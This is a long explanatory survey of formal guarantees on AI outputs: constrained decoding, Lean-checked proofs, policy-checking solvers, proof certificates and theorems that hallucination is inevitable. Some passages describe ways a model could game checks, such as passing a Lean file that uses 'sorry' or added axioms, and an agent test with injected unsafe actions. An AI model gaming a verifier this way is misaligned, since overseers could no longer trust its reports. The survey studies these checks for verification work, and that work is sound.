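A type system sorts values into kinds, such as numbers and pieces of text, and forbids operations on the wrong kind. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that about 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, are type errors and about 6% are grammar errors. In 2025, Mündler and colleagues built a decoder for TypeScript that runs a parser and a type checker on the unfinished program. The checker has to allow for what the model may write next. For example, if a program needs a number and `myString` is a piece of text, `1 + myString` is an error, but the model may be about to add `.length`, which gives the number of characters in the text.

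This decoder is designed to guarantee that a finished program obeys the type rules, so that the compiler accepts it. The program can still compute the wrong result. A function that should return the next perfect square after a given number could return the number it received, because both are numbers.

ChopChop lets programmers write their own rules. It builds a compact description of all the programs that could complete the text so far, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any are left. Its type rule covers part of TypeScript and keeps every well-typed program, but it also accepts some texts that cannot be completed. Nagy and colleagues tested it on 72 tasks that fit this part of the language, using three models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. Across all runs, 86% of the programs compiled, compared with 72% without constraints. Mündler and colleagues'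 decoder reached 96% on the same tasks, mainly because it covers more of the language.

#### Equivalence to another program

Nagy and colleagues also enforced a rule about meaning, which requires the model to rewrite a program without changing what it computes. ChopChop permits only programs that can be derived from the original using a fixed list of algebraic rules, such as x + y = y + x. CodeLlama-7B, constrained only by a grammar, rewrote start + (end − start) × scale as end × scale − start × scale, leaving out the final "+ start". ChopChop would have prevented the model from ending the program there. With a prompt that clearly marked where the code should go, the three models produced equivalent programs in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 26 without constraints.

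Of the guarantees for code, this one comes closest to correctness, but the original program must be correct, because every permitted rewrite will contain any bug that the original has.

#### Scripts that cannot crash

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a decoder, built at Netflix, for video game scripts meant to run as soon as a model has written them, with no programmer to fix mistakes. The decoder uses a tree of parsers. Each parser handles one kind of phrase, such as an expression that yields text, and has a list of the variables and functions available at that point. If the next phrase could be of several kinds, the tree grows a branch for each and drops branches as new tokens rule them out. For example, after the start of a line that defines a text variable, the tree allows a quotation, an opening bracket, or the name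 of something that yields text.

They prove that every script their system finishes will terminate and run without errors in their game. This guarantee depends largely on the programming language, a restricted version of Lua with no recursive functions and no references to missing objects. The game also limits how often loops can repeat. A script can still fail to match its description, for example by healing a monster it is supposed to poison.

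The theorem covers only finished scripts, and the decoder may never finish one. In 80 runs, the decoder failed only when it passed a limit of 1,500 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running without constraints, failed more often but produced 38 sets of scripts in the top quality band, compared with 33 for the constrained system, which used a smaller model. Both systems had a chance to correct their errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rated the scripts' quality, so this small difference may not mean much.

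#### Three kinds of unsafe C code

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) targets three errors in C programs: following a pointer that leads nowhere, dividing by zero, and using a variable before it has a value. To catch them, a monitor must track the values variables may have. If a function receives a number and immediately divides 16 by it, the monitor must reject the division, because the number may be zero. The division is safe if the program first exits whenever the number is zero.

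AGDecode translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with gaps for the parts not yet written. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy such formulas, then checks whether the gaps can be filled without any of the three errors. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method never misses one of these errors and never rejects a program that could still be completed without them, provided the solver always gives an answer.

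Real solvers sometimes run out of time. AGDecode can then reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but loses some valid programs, or accept it provisionally and rely on a later check of the whole text. The experiments used the provisional mode with a five-second limit, and 22% to 25% of the checks timed out. If a later check failed, the system could not go back and replace the token responsible. The experiments show that the monitor can catch these errors, but Maghera and colleagues do not report how many of the 77 tasks ended in a safe program, so it is unclear how often the system delivers a usable result. The guarantee does not cover other errors, such as reading past the end of an array.

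### Why a perfect monitor may be impossible

Nagy and colleagues point out that even if a program can check every finished text, completability is undecidable in general, which means that no program can determine it correctly in every case. Suppose that a permitted output consists of a computer program, a semicolon and a number n, and that the program must stop within n steps. A checker can test a finished output by running the program for n steps. But once the model has written the program and the semicolon, the monitor has to determine whether any n would work. This is the same as determining whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

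A monitor for a rich property must therefore either reject tokens whose validity it cannot determine, which makes it sound but incomplete, or accept them, which makes it complete but unsound. Typing rules are already rich enough to force this choice, since no sound and complete monitor exists for the part of TypeScript that ChopChop covers. The alternative is to simplify the language, as Li and colleagues did.

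### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

Even a perfect monitor changes which permitted outputs the model tends to write. In TypeScript, "const" declares a variable whose value cannot change, and "let" declares one whose value can. Suppose a model starts 90% of its programs with "const" but then changes the variable in 99% of them, which breaks the type rules. It starts the other 10% with "let", and 90% of those are valid. Valid "const" programs then make up 0.9% of its output and valid "let" programs 9%, so about 91% of its valid programs use "let".

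With masking, the decoder picks "const" about 90% of the time, because either word can still lead to a valid program and the monitor masks neither. When the model reaches the line that would change the variable, the monitor masks that line and leaves only continuations to which the model gave low probability. The finished program obeys the rules, but the model would hardly ever have written it without masking. Generating whole programs and discarding the invalid ones would keep valid programs in the proportions the model gives them, but would take about ten attempts for each valid program.

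Nagy and colleagues saw CodeLlama-7B make this mistake with a variable called "divisors". They report that a model usually cannot recover when the type rule blocks such a change. It may fill the rest of the program with spaces and comments or, in the worst case, write increasingly nested arithmetic until time runs out. Researchers have proposed restoring the right proportions by sampling repeatedly, but these methods are guaranteed to reach them only if sampling continues indefinitely.

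### When constraints make programs worse

Biagiola and colleagues tested Mündler and colleagues' decoder on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. They used two collections of TypeScript tasks and three temperatures, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its task. Unconstrained generation had a higher average rate of correct programs in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the tasks in one collection without constraints and 72.3% with them.

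The constraints did not reliably increase the share of programs that compiled. They raised it for Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama-34B in several settings but lowered it for Qwen from 98.1% to 90.9%. Excluding runs that hit the time or length limit, the decoder returned an invalid program in only 0.69% of cases, so it was close to sound. The problems came mainly from unfinished programs and from valid programs that the monitor blocked.

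One task asked for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, Gemma-2-2B wrote a function that called a helper, isPalindrome, defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the monitor does not support references to functions that come later. With the monitor on, once the model had written "is", only existing names were allowed, and the model completed the word as isNaN, a standard function that checks whether a value is not a number. The finished program compiled but did not count palindromes. In other runs, the same restriction sent the model into a loop. The monitor would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 Gemma-2-2B programs that the ordinary compiler accepted.

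Nagy and colleagues found clear benefits from type constraints, but they counted programs that compiled, not programs that passed tests, and used only tasks that fit the part of the language their monitor covers. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other.

Training the model to suit the monitor helps somewhat. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded models for writing programs that the monitor accepted, and Qwen's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with 82.0% without constraints. Gemma-2-2B's constrained and unconstrained scores became almost equal, partly because the unconstrained score fell.

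#### What a complete monitor changes

To isolate the effect of completeness, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, because its grammar allows a complete monitor. They asked models to write 100 documents and counted those that matched a reference document exactly. Enforcing the grammar raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 31.3% to 48.1% and Qwen-2.5-32B's from 40.3% to 41.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, scored 62.5% with or without the grammar because it hardly ever made a syntax error. These gains come from enforcing grammar in a simple format, so they are weak evidence of what a complete type checker would achieve.

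Biagiola and colleagues then removed features from the grammar. Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign cut the 80-billion-parameter model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, although every document can be written without that space. The model strongly tended to write the space, and masking it usually led the model to generate the wrong text until it ran out of time. A monitor can therefore greatly lower a model's score by rejecting something trivial that the model writes often.

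The complete grammar also did not prevent one kind of error. TOML forbids defining the same key twice in a document, but a context-free grammar cannot express this rule. In 1,000 attempts without constraints, Qwen-2.5-32B wrote 102 invalid documents, 66 of which had conflicting keys. With the grammar, 6.6% of its documents were still invalid.

Biagiola and colleagues recommend putting soundness before completeness when designers cannot have both, so that every finished program is correct, but their own results support the opposite choice. A final check with the ordinary compiler makes any decoder sound, whereas no later check can recover the valid programs that an incomplete monitor blocks. A complete monitor with a final check gives the same guarantee, although some attempts will fail the check and the system will have to try again or abstain.

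### Masking tokens that conflict with known facts

*Truth-Aware Decoding* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) extends the method from code to facts. Its decoder uses an oracle, a procedure that marks each possible next token as safe or unsafe based on a knowledge base. At each step, the decoder outputs the most probable safe token, or stops if there is none.

The paper's first result is that if the oracle is sound, everything the decoder writes is consistent with the knowledge base. Soundness here means that adding a safe token to a consistent text always gives another consistent text. The empty text is assumed to be consistent, so the text stays consistent after each token. The proof is valid, but its premise contains nearly all of its conclusion. In the formal version, the knowledge base is a set of permitted token sequences, and the theorem amounts to saying that a decoder that never leaves the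 set stays inside it. Someone still has to determine which sentences belong in the set.

The main theorem also requires the oracle to be complete, so that it never marks a truthful continuation as unsafe. Let x be the text that the decoder writes, y any truthful text, and j the first position where they differ. Then

P(x₁ … xⱼ) ≥ P(y₁ … yⱼ).

The two texts share their first j − 1 tokens. Completeness keeps the next token of y available, and the decoder picks the most probable available token, so the token it picks is at least as probable as y's. The theorem compares the texts only up to this token. If the decoder picks a token with probability 0.6 whose best continuation has probability 0.3, over a token with probability 0.4 whose best continuation has probability 0.9, its answer has probability 0.18 while the truthful alternative has 0.36. The result shows that masking preserves the model's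 ranking of the available tokens at each step, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

Alpay and Alakkad offer little evidence that a working oracle can meet these premises. They report that accuracy rises from 72% to 89% on 1,000 questions, but they present this as a numerical example and name neither a model nor a data set. In the example, 11% of the answers are still wrong, which could not happen with a sound oracle and a true knowledge base. Their speed estimates are also hard to reconcile. They estimate 7.7 seconds for 128 tokens, or about 17 tokens per second, but elsewhere they estimate 553 million tokens per second by assuming that a token takes fewer than five processor cycles. They also formalise the first theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and demonstrate it with a vocabulary of three tokens called "fact", "support" and "filler". The oracle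 forbids "filler", and the decoder writes "fact" three times.

#### A birthplace and three database entries

An invented database illustrates what the premises require. Its three entries are that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, that Warsaw is in Poland, and that Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics. A user asks which city Curie was born in and which country that city is in today. After "Marie Curie was born in", the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6, Warsaw 0.3 and Kraków 0.1, so greedy decoding would choose "Paris".

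An oracle can be lenient and mask only claims that contradict a database entry, or strict and mask every claim that no entry supports. The fact-checking component that Alpay and Alakkad specify is lenient, since it blocks a claim only if it finds a mismatch.

| State of the database | Lenient oracle | Strict oracle |
|---|---|---|
| All three entries are present and correct | Allows "Warsaw, in Poland" and masks "Paris" | The same |
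| The birthplace entry is missing | Allows "Paris", so the decoder writes it | Masks every city, including Warsaw |
| The country entry comes from an atlas of 1900 and puts Warsaw in Russia | Allows "Warsaw, in Russia" and masks "Warsaw, in Poland" | The same |
| The decoder uses only the prize entry, which is irrelevant to the question | Allows "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" as the whole answer | The same |

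Even with a perfect database, the oracle needs a rule that each person has only one birthplace. Without it, "Paris" would count as a second birthplace and would not contradict "Warsaw".

When the birthplace entry is missing, the strict oracle blocks both the false answer and the true one. Alpay and Alakkad describe a fallback for difficult cases, in which the system adds up the probabilities of all the safe tokens, looks for more documents if the total is below a threshold, and abstains if they don't help. The lenient oracle can trigger this fallback in the wrong case. If the entry is missing, all three cities count as safe and the total is 1, so the system writes "Paris" without looking for more documents. If the entry is present, only Warsaw is safe and the total is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the system then searches, and may abstain, even though the database contains the answer.

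The outdated entry does more harm, because it can make a correct model give a wrong answer. Even if the model gives Poland a probability of 0.95, both oracles mask it and allow Russia. The answer is still consistent with the database, so the theorem holds. The sentence about the Nobel Prize is also consistent and true, but it doesn't answer the question.

Ordinary prose is also hard to monitor because a sentence that starts out false can end up true. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" can continue "many people believe, but in fact she was born in Warsaw". A complete monitor must therefore allow "Paris". The next clause can correct almost any false statement, so such a monitor would mask very little before the end of the text. A monitor that masks "Paris" immediately is incomplete in the same way as the type checker that rejected isPalindrome because its definition came later. A designer can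 avoid this by permitting only fixed sentence forms, such as "X was born in Y", which a program can compare directly with the database, but then a simple database search could answer the question without a language model.

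## Answers with machine-checked proofs

A monitor that works token by token has to judge unfinished text, which can be impossible even when the finished text is easy to check. A developer can avoid this problem by letting the model write freely and requiring it to attach a proof that the finished answer meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, and the system releases the answer only if the proof passes. The guarantee then holds with certainty for that individual answer, and it requires no calibration set or assumptions about how the model works.

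### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking a proposed answer, such as 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. It doesn't matter whether the proposal comes from a mathematician or from a program that guesses wrongly 999 times in 1,000, because wrong guesses waste time but never pass the check.

A formal proof is easier to check than to find. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules, so a checker only has to compare the steps with the rules. Finding a proof requires choosing among a huge number of possible steps, and the search may never end if no proof exists.

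The method is therefore sound as long as the checker is correct, even if the model is unreliable. Its completeness depends on the model, because the system has to abstain when the model cannot find a proof of a true answer.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. In its logic, every statement is a type, much as `number` and `string` are types in TypeScript, and a proof of that statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement.

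A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. Users usually write proofs with short commands called tactics, such as one that solves linear inequalities. Tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, but each one has to produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof fail, but only a bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof pass.

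A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they plan to finish later, and gives only a warning. Users can also declare any statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A model trained or prompted to produce a file that compiles could do either.

The command `#print axioms` exposes both by listing everything a theorem assumes, directly or through other theorems. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and any assumptions the certificate declares. The first standard axiom treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as a single object.

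Even after a clean audit, somebody has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. If a file defines a prime as any odd number above 1, Lean will accept a proof that 9 is prime. The reader can skip the proof itself, which may be thousands of times longer than the statement.

### Mathematics as the strongest case

Mathematics suits this method because its terms have exact definitions, and Lean's users have formalized many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their proofs were in prose, which people had to grade. The company Harmonic reported Lean proofs for five of the same problems. Prose proofs are much harder to grade for research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten such problems, acknowledges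 that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs of new research results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it.

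#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

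The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction in the two others that depended on it. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

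The share with Lean proofs was much lower than 42% in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in the field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalized proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

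Only a tiny proportion of published research exists in Lean, according to a passage discussed on Lean Zulip (2026), a forum for Lean users. This is one obstacle because a human author can cite a theorem from a journal, but a Lean proof that needs the same theorem has to prove it or assume it as an axiom.

Lean also checks only the theorem, not the claims made about it, so a press release can exaggerate the novelty of a result whose proof is valid. OpenAI said its ten August problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

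#### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

A Lean proof does not show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Astra instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the file compiled could conclude that the faulty proof was right.

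Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives, and needs information about four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five more, not four, because its proof adds up a different infinite series. It therefore proves less than the paper claims. The paper and the Lean code also differ in a later bound on pressure and in the argument for it.

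They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore have much more confidence in the final theorem than in the paper's intermediate steps. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative lemma elsewhere is relying on something Lean has not checked.

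Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, account for this limit in their procedure. One instance of GPT-5 proposes a proof in prose, and another looks for mistakes and sends it back for revision. When the second instance finds no more mistakes, the model translates the proof into Lean. A person checks that the premises and conclusion still match the original theorem, and Lean checks the steps. If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the Lean proof is a valid proof of the theorem, but the prose version may still be wrong. The authors report that formalization took much longer than they expected, and they warn readers not to treat any of their proofs as correct yet.

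A proof also gives no assurance to people who cannot see it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it.

### Programs that come with proofs

A proof can also show that a program does what its specification requires for every input. Type rules enforced during generation give a weaker guarantee of this kind. A full specification of a sorting program, by contrast, requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the same items as the input.

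This kind of proof has worked in practice. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, they found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

People wrote CompCert's specification, but a language model can now write the specification, the program and the proof. If the model's specification for a sorting program doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is in order. A specification can also be impossible to violate. For example, every program satisfies a specification that covers only inputs both above 5 and below 3, because no such inputs exist.

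When the same model writes both the specification and the program, a proof shows only that the two agree. If a user asks for the largest transaction of the month and the model thinks this means the latest one, it can write a specification and a program for the latest transaction and prove that they agree. In Verina, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict in only about half of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but a proof does not show which specifications are wrong.

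People can catch many of these mistakes by reading the specification, which is often much shorter than the program, and by testing it on examples. For the input [3, 1, 2], a specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [1, 2] and the empty list. Such tests cannot show that a specification is right, but testing the empty list would expose the missing requirement.

### The formalization gap

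Outside mathematics and programming, most rules exist only in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into formal statements before a program can check anything. The formalization gap is the possible difference in meaning between the original sentence and its formal translation.

For example, a company's handbook might state that staff with over twelve months' service get 20 days' leave, and that everyone else gets 15. A model translates "over twelve months" as "at least twelve months". An employee who has worked there for exactly twelve months asks how much leave she gets, and the chatbot tells her 20 days. In Lean, the mistranslated rule and the proof of the answer take two lines:

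```
def leave (months : Nat) : Nat := if months ≥ 12 then 20 else 15
theorem answer : leave 12 = 20 := rfl
```

The last word, `rfl`, makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they are equal. Twelve is at least twelve, so the calculation gives 20 and the kernel accepts the proof. The proof contains no placeholder or added axiom, so it also passes the audit. But the answer is false, because the handbook gives this employee 15 days. With `>` in place of `≥`, Lean would reject the proof.

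Casual testing could easily miss the mistake, because both versions give 15 days to someone with six months' service and 20 days to someone with eighteen. They differ only at exactly twelve months. Employees may well ask about their leave on the day they reach one year, so this case could be more common among real questions than in a test.

Even with the correct symbol, the translation can still misstate the rule, because `Nat` stands for whole numbers. Someone with twelve months and one day of service has worked more than twelve months, but a system that counts completed months records 12 and gives her only 15 days. A faithful version has to store dates, and someone has to decide how to treat unpaid leave and previous employment, and who counts as staff. The handbook may not settle these questions, in which case no translation is uniquely right.

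#### How often translations are wrong

Most measurements of translation errors come from mathematics. In 2022, Wu and colleagues had language models translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, and found that about a quarter of the translations were perfect. Those models are long out of date. In 2025, Ospanov and colleagues reviewed miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition problems that people had formalized, and found that the formal statement differed from the prose in more than half of the problems.

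Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process, in which a model had to read a problem in prose, formalize it and prove it. They counted a solution only if the formal proof matched the original problem. The best combination of models solved about 36% of the problems, although earlier studies had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. After the researchers corrected the errors in the collection's statements, the best result rose to about 70%, so those errors had considerably distorted the measurements.

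These rates do not carry over to staff handbooks, whose rules use simpler logic than competition problems but vaguer words. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether a program ever stops, so no program can do it correctly in every case. A system can still translate many ordinary rules correctly, and people can help by rewriting the ambiguous ones.

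### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a product that applies this method to company policies. It made Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. The process has four steps:

1. A customer uploads a policy. A language model extracts variables, such as months of service and days of leave, and writes the rules in formal logic.
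2. The customer reviews the rules, tries them on test questions and corrects them.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables.
4. A solver of the kind that AGDecode uses compares the translated answer with the rules.

Let R stand for the policy's rules, F for the facts in the question and C for the claim in the answer. If the solver proves that R, F and "not C" cannot all be true, the claim follows from the policy and the system labels it valid. If R, F and C cannot all be true, the claim contradicts the policy and is invalid. If R and F are consistent with both C and "not C", the claim neither follows from the policy nor contradicts it. The system can also report that a text is too ambiguous to translate.

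In the leave example, R is the mistranslated rule, F gives twelve months of service, and C gives 20 days of leave. The solver cannot find values that make R and F true and C false, so it labels the false answer valid. The customer's review in the second step is the main chance to catch this error. Errors in the third step are harder to catch because each question needs a new translation. If an employee writes "I've been here a year", a model has to decide whether this means exactly twelve months or a little more.

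#### The 99% figures

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the product, which is its own figure for the best case, not the average. The figure measures how often the checks give the right verdict, not how often the chatbot is right. The checks may be less accurate for a customer whose policy is vaguer than the ones Amazon tested.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, gives more detail. Their system also uses a model to translate the policy, with optional human help, before it checks any answers. When correctness matters most, it translates each answer several times and uses logic to test whether the translations are equivalent. A translation with "over twelve months" and one with "at least twelve months" would fail this test, because they differ at exactly twelve months. But the test misses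 any mistake that appears in every translation, and Kohli found that language models often share errors.

Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99% on their own benchmarks, which they describe as a near-zero rate of false positives, meaning statements that the system labels valid although they do not follow from the policy. To work out what share of approved answers are wrong, users would also need to know how many correct answers the checks approve. Suppose that a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong, and that the checks approve 1% of the wrong ones, or 10. About 0.1% of approved answers are then wrong if the checks approve 90% of the right answers, and about 2% if they approve only 5% of the right answers.

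Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Nihill in *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations* that people still decide what should be true. He said the method is less useful for ambiguous questions, such as whether an experimental idea in physics is "true". He imagines a record of the reasoning that customers could check independently when a chatbot books travel or gives financial advice.

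### Proofs about the steps around a model

In the preprint that defines the audit for added axioms, Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, proposes using Lean to check the outputs of ordinary language models even when nobody can formalize the whole answer. His method, computational verification, shows that an output meets a stated condition, given the data that the rest of the system supplies. For example, a proof could show that source documents contradict at most 5% of an answer's claims, assuming that another model has judged each claim correctly. He does not attempt semantic verification, which would show that an answer matches the world, such as that a diagnosis is correct.

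He calls the line between these parts a trust boundary. The language model and its helpers are on one side, and Lean checks calculations on the other. Each certificate has to name every assumption it takes from the unproved side. Koomullil sorts assumptions into four tiers:

| Assumption | Example | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's standard axioms | The three axioms that the audit permits | No, they are the foundation |
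| Unfinished mathematics | A standard inequality not yet connected to Mathlib | Yes |
| Cryptography | Nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint | Koomullil expects so, after more formalization |
| Judgements by models or people | Two sentences have the same meaning | No |

The last tier has five named assumptions: that paraphrases preserve meaning, that sources support claims, that a model has split an answer faithfully into claims, that confidence scores for reasoning steps are reliable, and that repeated samples are independent. Koomullil wants companies to back each one with regular tests on their own kind of data. An auditor can then see exactly what a certificate depends on, though the assumptions may still be false.

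#### Claims that sources support and contradict

The part of the system most relevant to hallucination checks an answer against retrieved documents. One model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight. Another estimates how strongly the documents support and contradict each claim. The system then labels each claim as supported, contradicted, both or neither. It releases the answer only if supported claims make up at least a set share of the total weight and claims with contradicting evidence make up no more than a set share. Lean proves that the system applied these limits correctly.

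Koomullil illustrates this with an invented medical answer containing five claims, whose weights total 8. The documents support the diagnosis, the recommended drug and its dose frequency, which have a combined weight of 6. They contradict the claim that the patient has no relevant allergy, which has a weight of 1.5, and give too little evidence about the follow-up schedule. The contradicted claim makes up about 19% of the total weight, above a 5% limit, so the system blocks the full answer.

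The system can then look for the set of claims that has the greatest total weight and meets all the rules. One rule permits the drug recommendation only if the allergy claim has support. The system therefore releases the diagnosis and dose frequency and drops the other three claims. A filter that removed only contradicted claims would have kept the drug recommendation. This selection resembles the methods that delete claims or reasoning steps, but it has no proven bound on the share of remaining claims that are false.

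#### The test on HotpotQA

Koomullil tested the release rule on HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that often require facts from more than one document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers from the relevant passages. To test contradictions, Koomullil altered claims by negating them, swapping names or changing details. He kept the 264 of 300 examples in which at least two of three models judged that the altered claim contradicted the sources.

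The system blocked all 264 answers with injected contradictions. It also wrongly blocked 13 of 203 unaltered answers (6.4%) when it required supported claims to make up at least 50% of an answer's weight. At 90%, the threshold Koomullil had originally registered, it wrongly blocked 22.7%. He also rewrote three of his six hypotheses after earlier runs showed that the original versions could not work, and all six then passed.

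The perfect score on the 264 examples would only support an upper bound of about 1.1% on the share of contradictions missed, even if the examples were a random sample of contradictions. They were easier than a random sample because the panel had removed those that most of its members did not recognize. GPT-5 was on the panel and also judged support and contradiction in the tested system, so the selection favoured contradictions that GPT-5 could detect.

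A much simpler rule did almost as well. It used the same kind of model judgement but ignored how much of the answer had support, and blocked an answer when it found a sufficiently strong contradiction. It caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the unaltered ones. The high detection rate therefore came mainly from the model's judgements, not the proof. The proof lets an outsider confirm that the system followed its stated rule. Koomullil estimates that checking a certificate usually takes less than a tenth of a second, but that producing the certificates could take 5 to 20 times the resources needed for the original answer in the most demanding settings.

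#### What the certificates cannot catch

Koomullil states that his system cannot catch hallucinations that recur in every sample and agree with a corrupted collection of documents. If a company's files wrongly give Sydney as Australia's capital and the model repeats this every time, the certificate is still valid. He also acknowledges that the judging model may mistakenly mark a false claim as supported, and that the model splitting the answer may leave out a claim that the sources contradict.

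A separate test shows that a proof can be correct even when its specification is incomplete. Koomullil used Lean to check whether actions proposed by an AI agent met safety conditions, such as deleting only files that belong to the user. These proofs needed no axioms, not even the three standard ones. When he injected 18 unsafe actions, the system blocked 12, compared with 5 for a list of forbidden commands. Of the six that got through, he attributes one to a missing safety condition and counts the other five as within the agent's declared budget.

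## Theorems that say hallucination cannot be eliminated

A system that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, so any proof that hallucination is inevitable needs premises that exclude that system. The proof applies to a real chatbot only if the chatbot meets those premises. The main proofs come from computability theory, statistics, formal language theory and economics.

### The diagonal argument

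*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination in a simplified "formal world", where every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function f. A language model is any program that always finishes and produces an answer. It hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists the models in rows and the questions in columns. It then constructs a truth that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. In this invented example, the answers on the diagonal are in bold:

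| | What is the capital of Australia? | What is 7 × 8? | How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Canberra** | 56 | 1 |
| Model B | Canberra | **54** | 2 |
| Model C | Sydney | 56 | **1** |
| Constructed truth | Perth | 56 | 2 |

Each model gets at least one question wrong in the constructed world. Model A answers all three correctly in the real world, but it fails in the constructed one because Australia's capital there is Perth.

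A slightly different construction produces infinitely many errors. The correct answer to each question must now differ from the answers of every model listed so far, so it cannot be 56 or 54 for the second question, or 1 or 2 for the third. With an endless list of questions, Model A is wrong from the first question onwards, Model B from the second and Model C from the third.

More training does not help, because each row of the full table stands for a model at one stage of its training. Once a model learns the constructed answer to one question, it corresponds to a later row, where the construction makes it fail on a different question. Letting a model check its own answers or several models vote doesn't help either, because the combination is itself a program, so the same construction applies to it.

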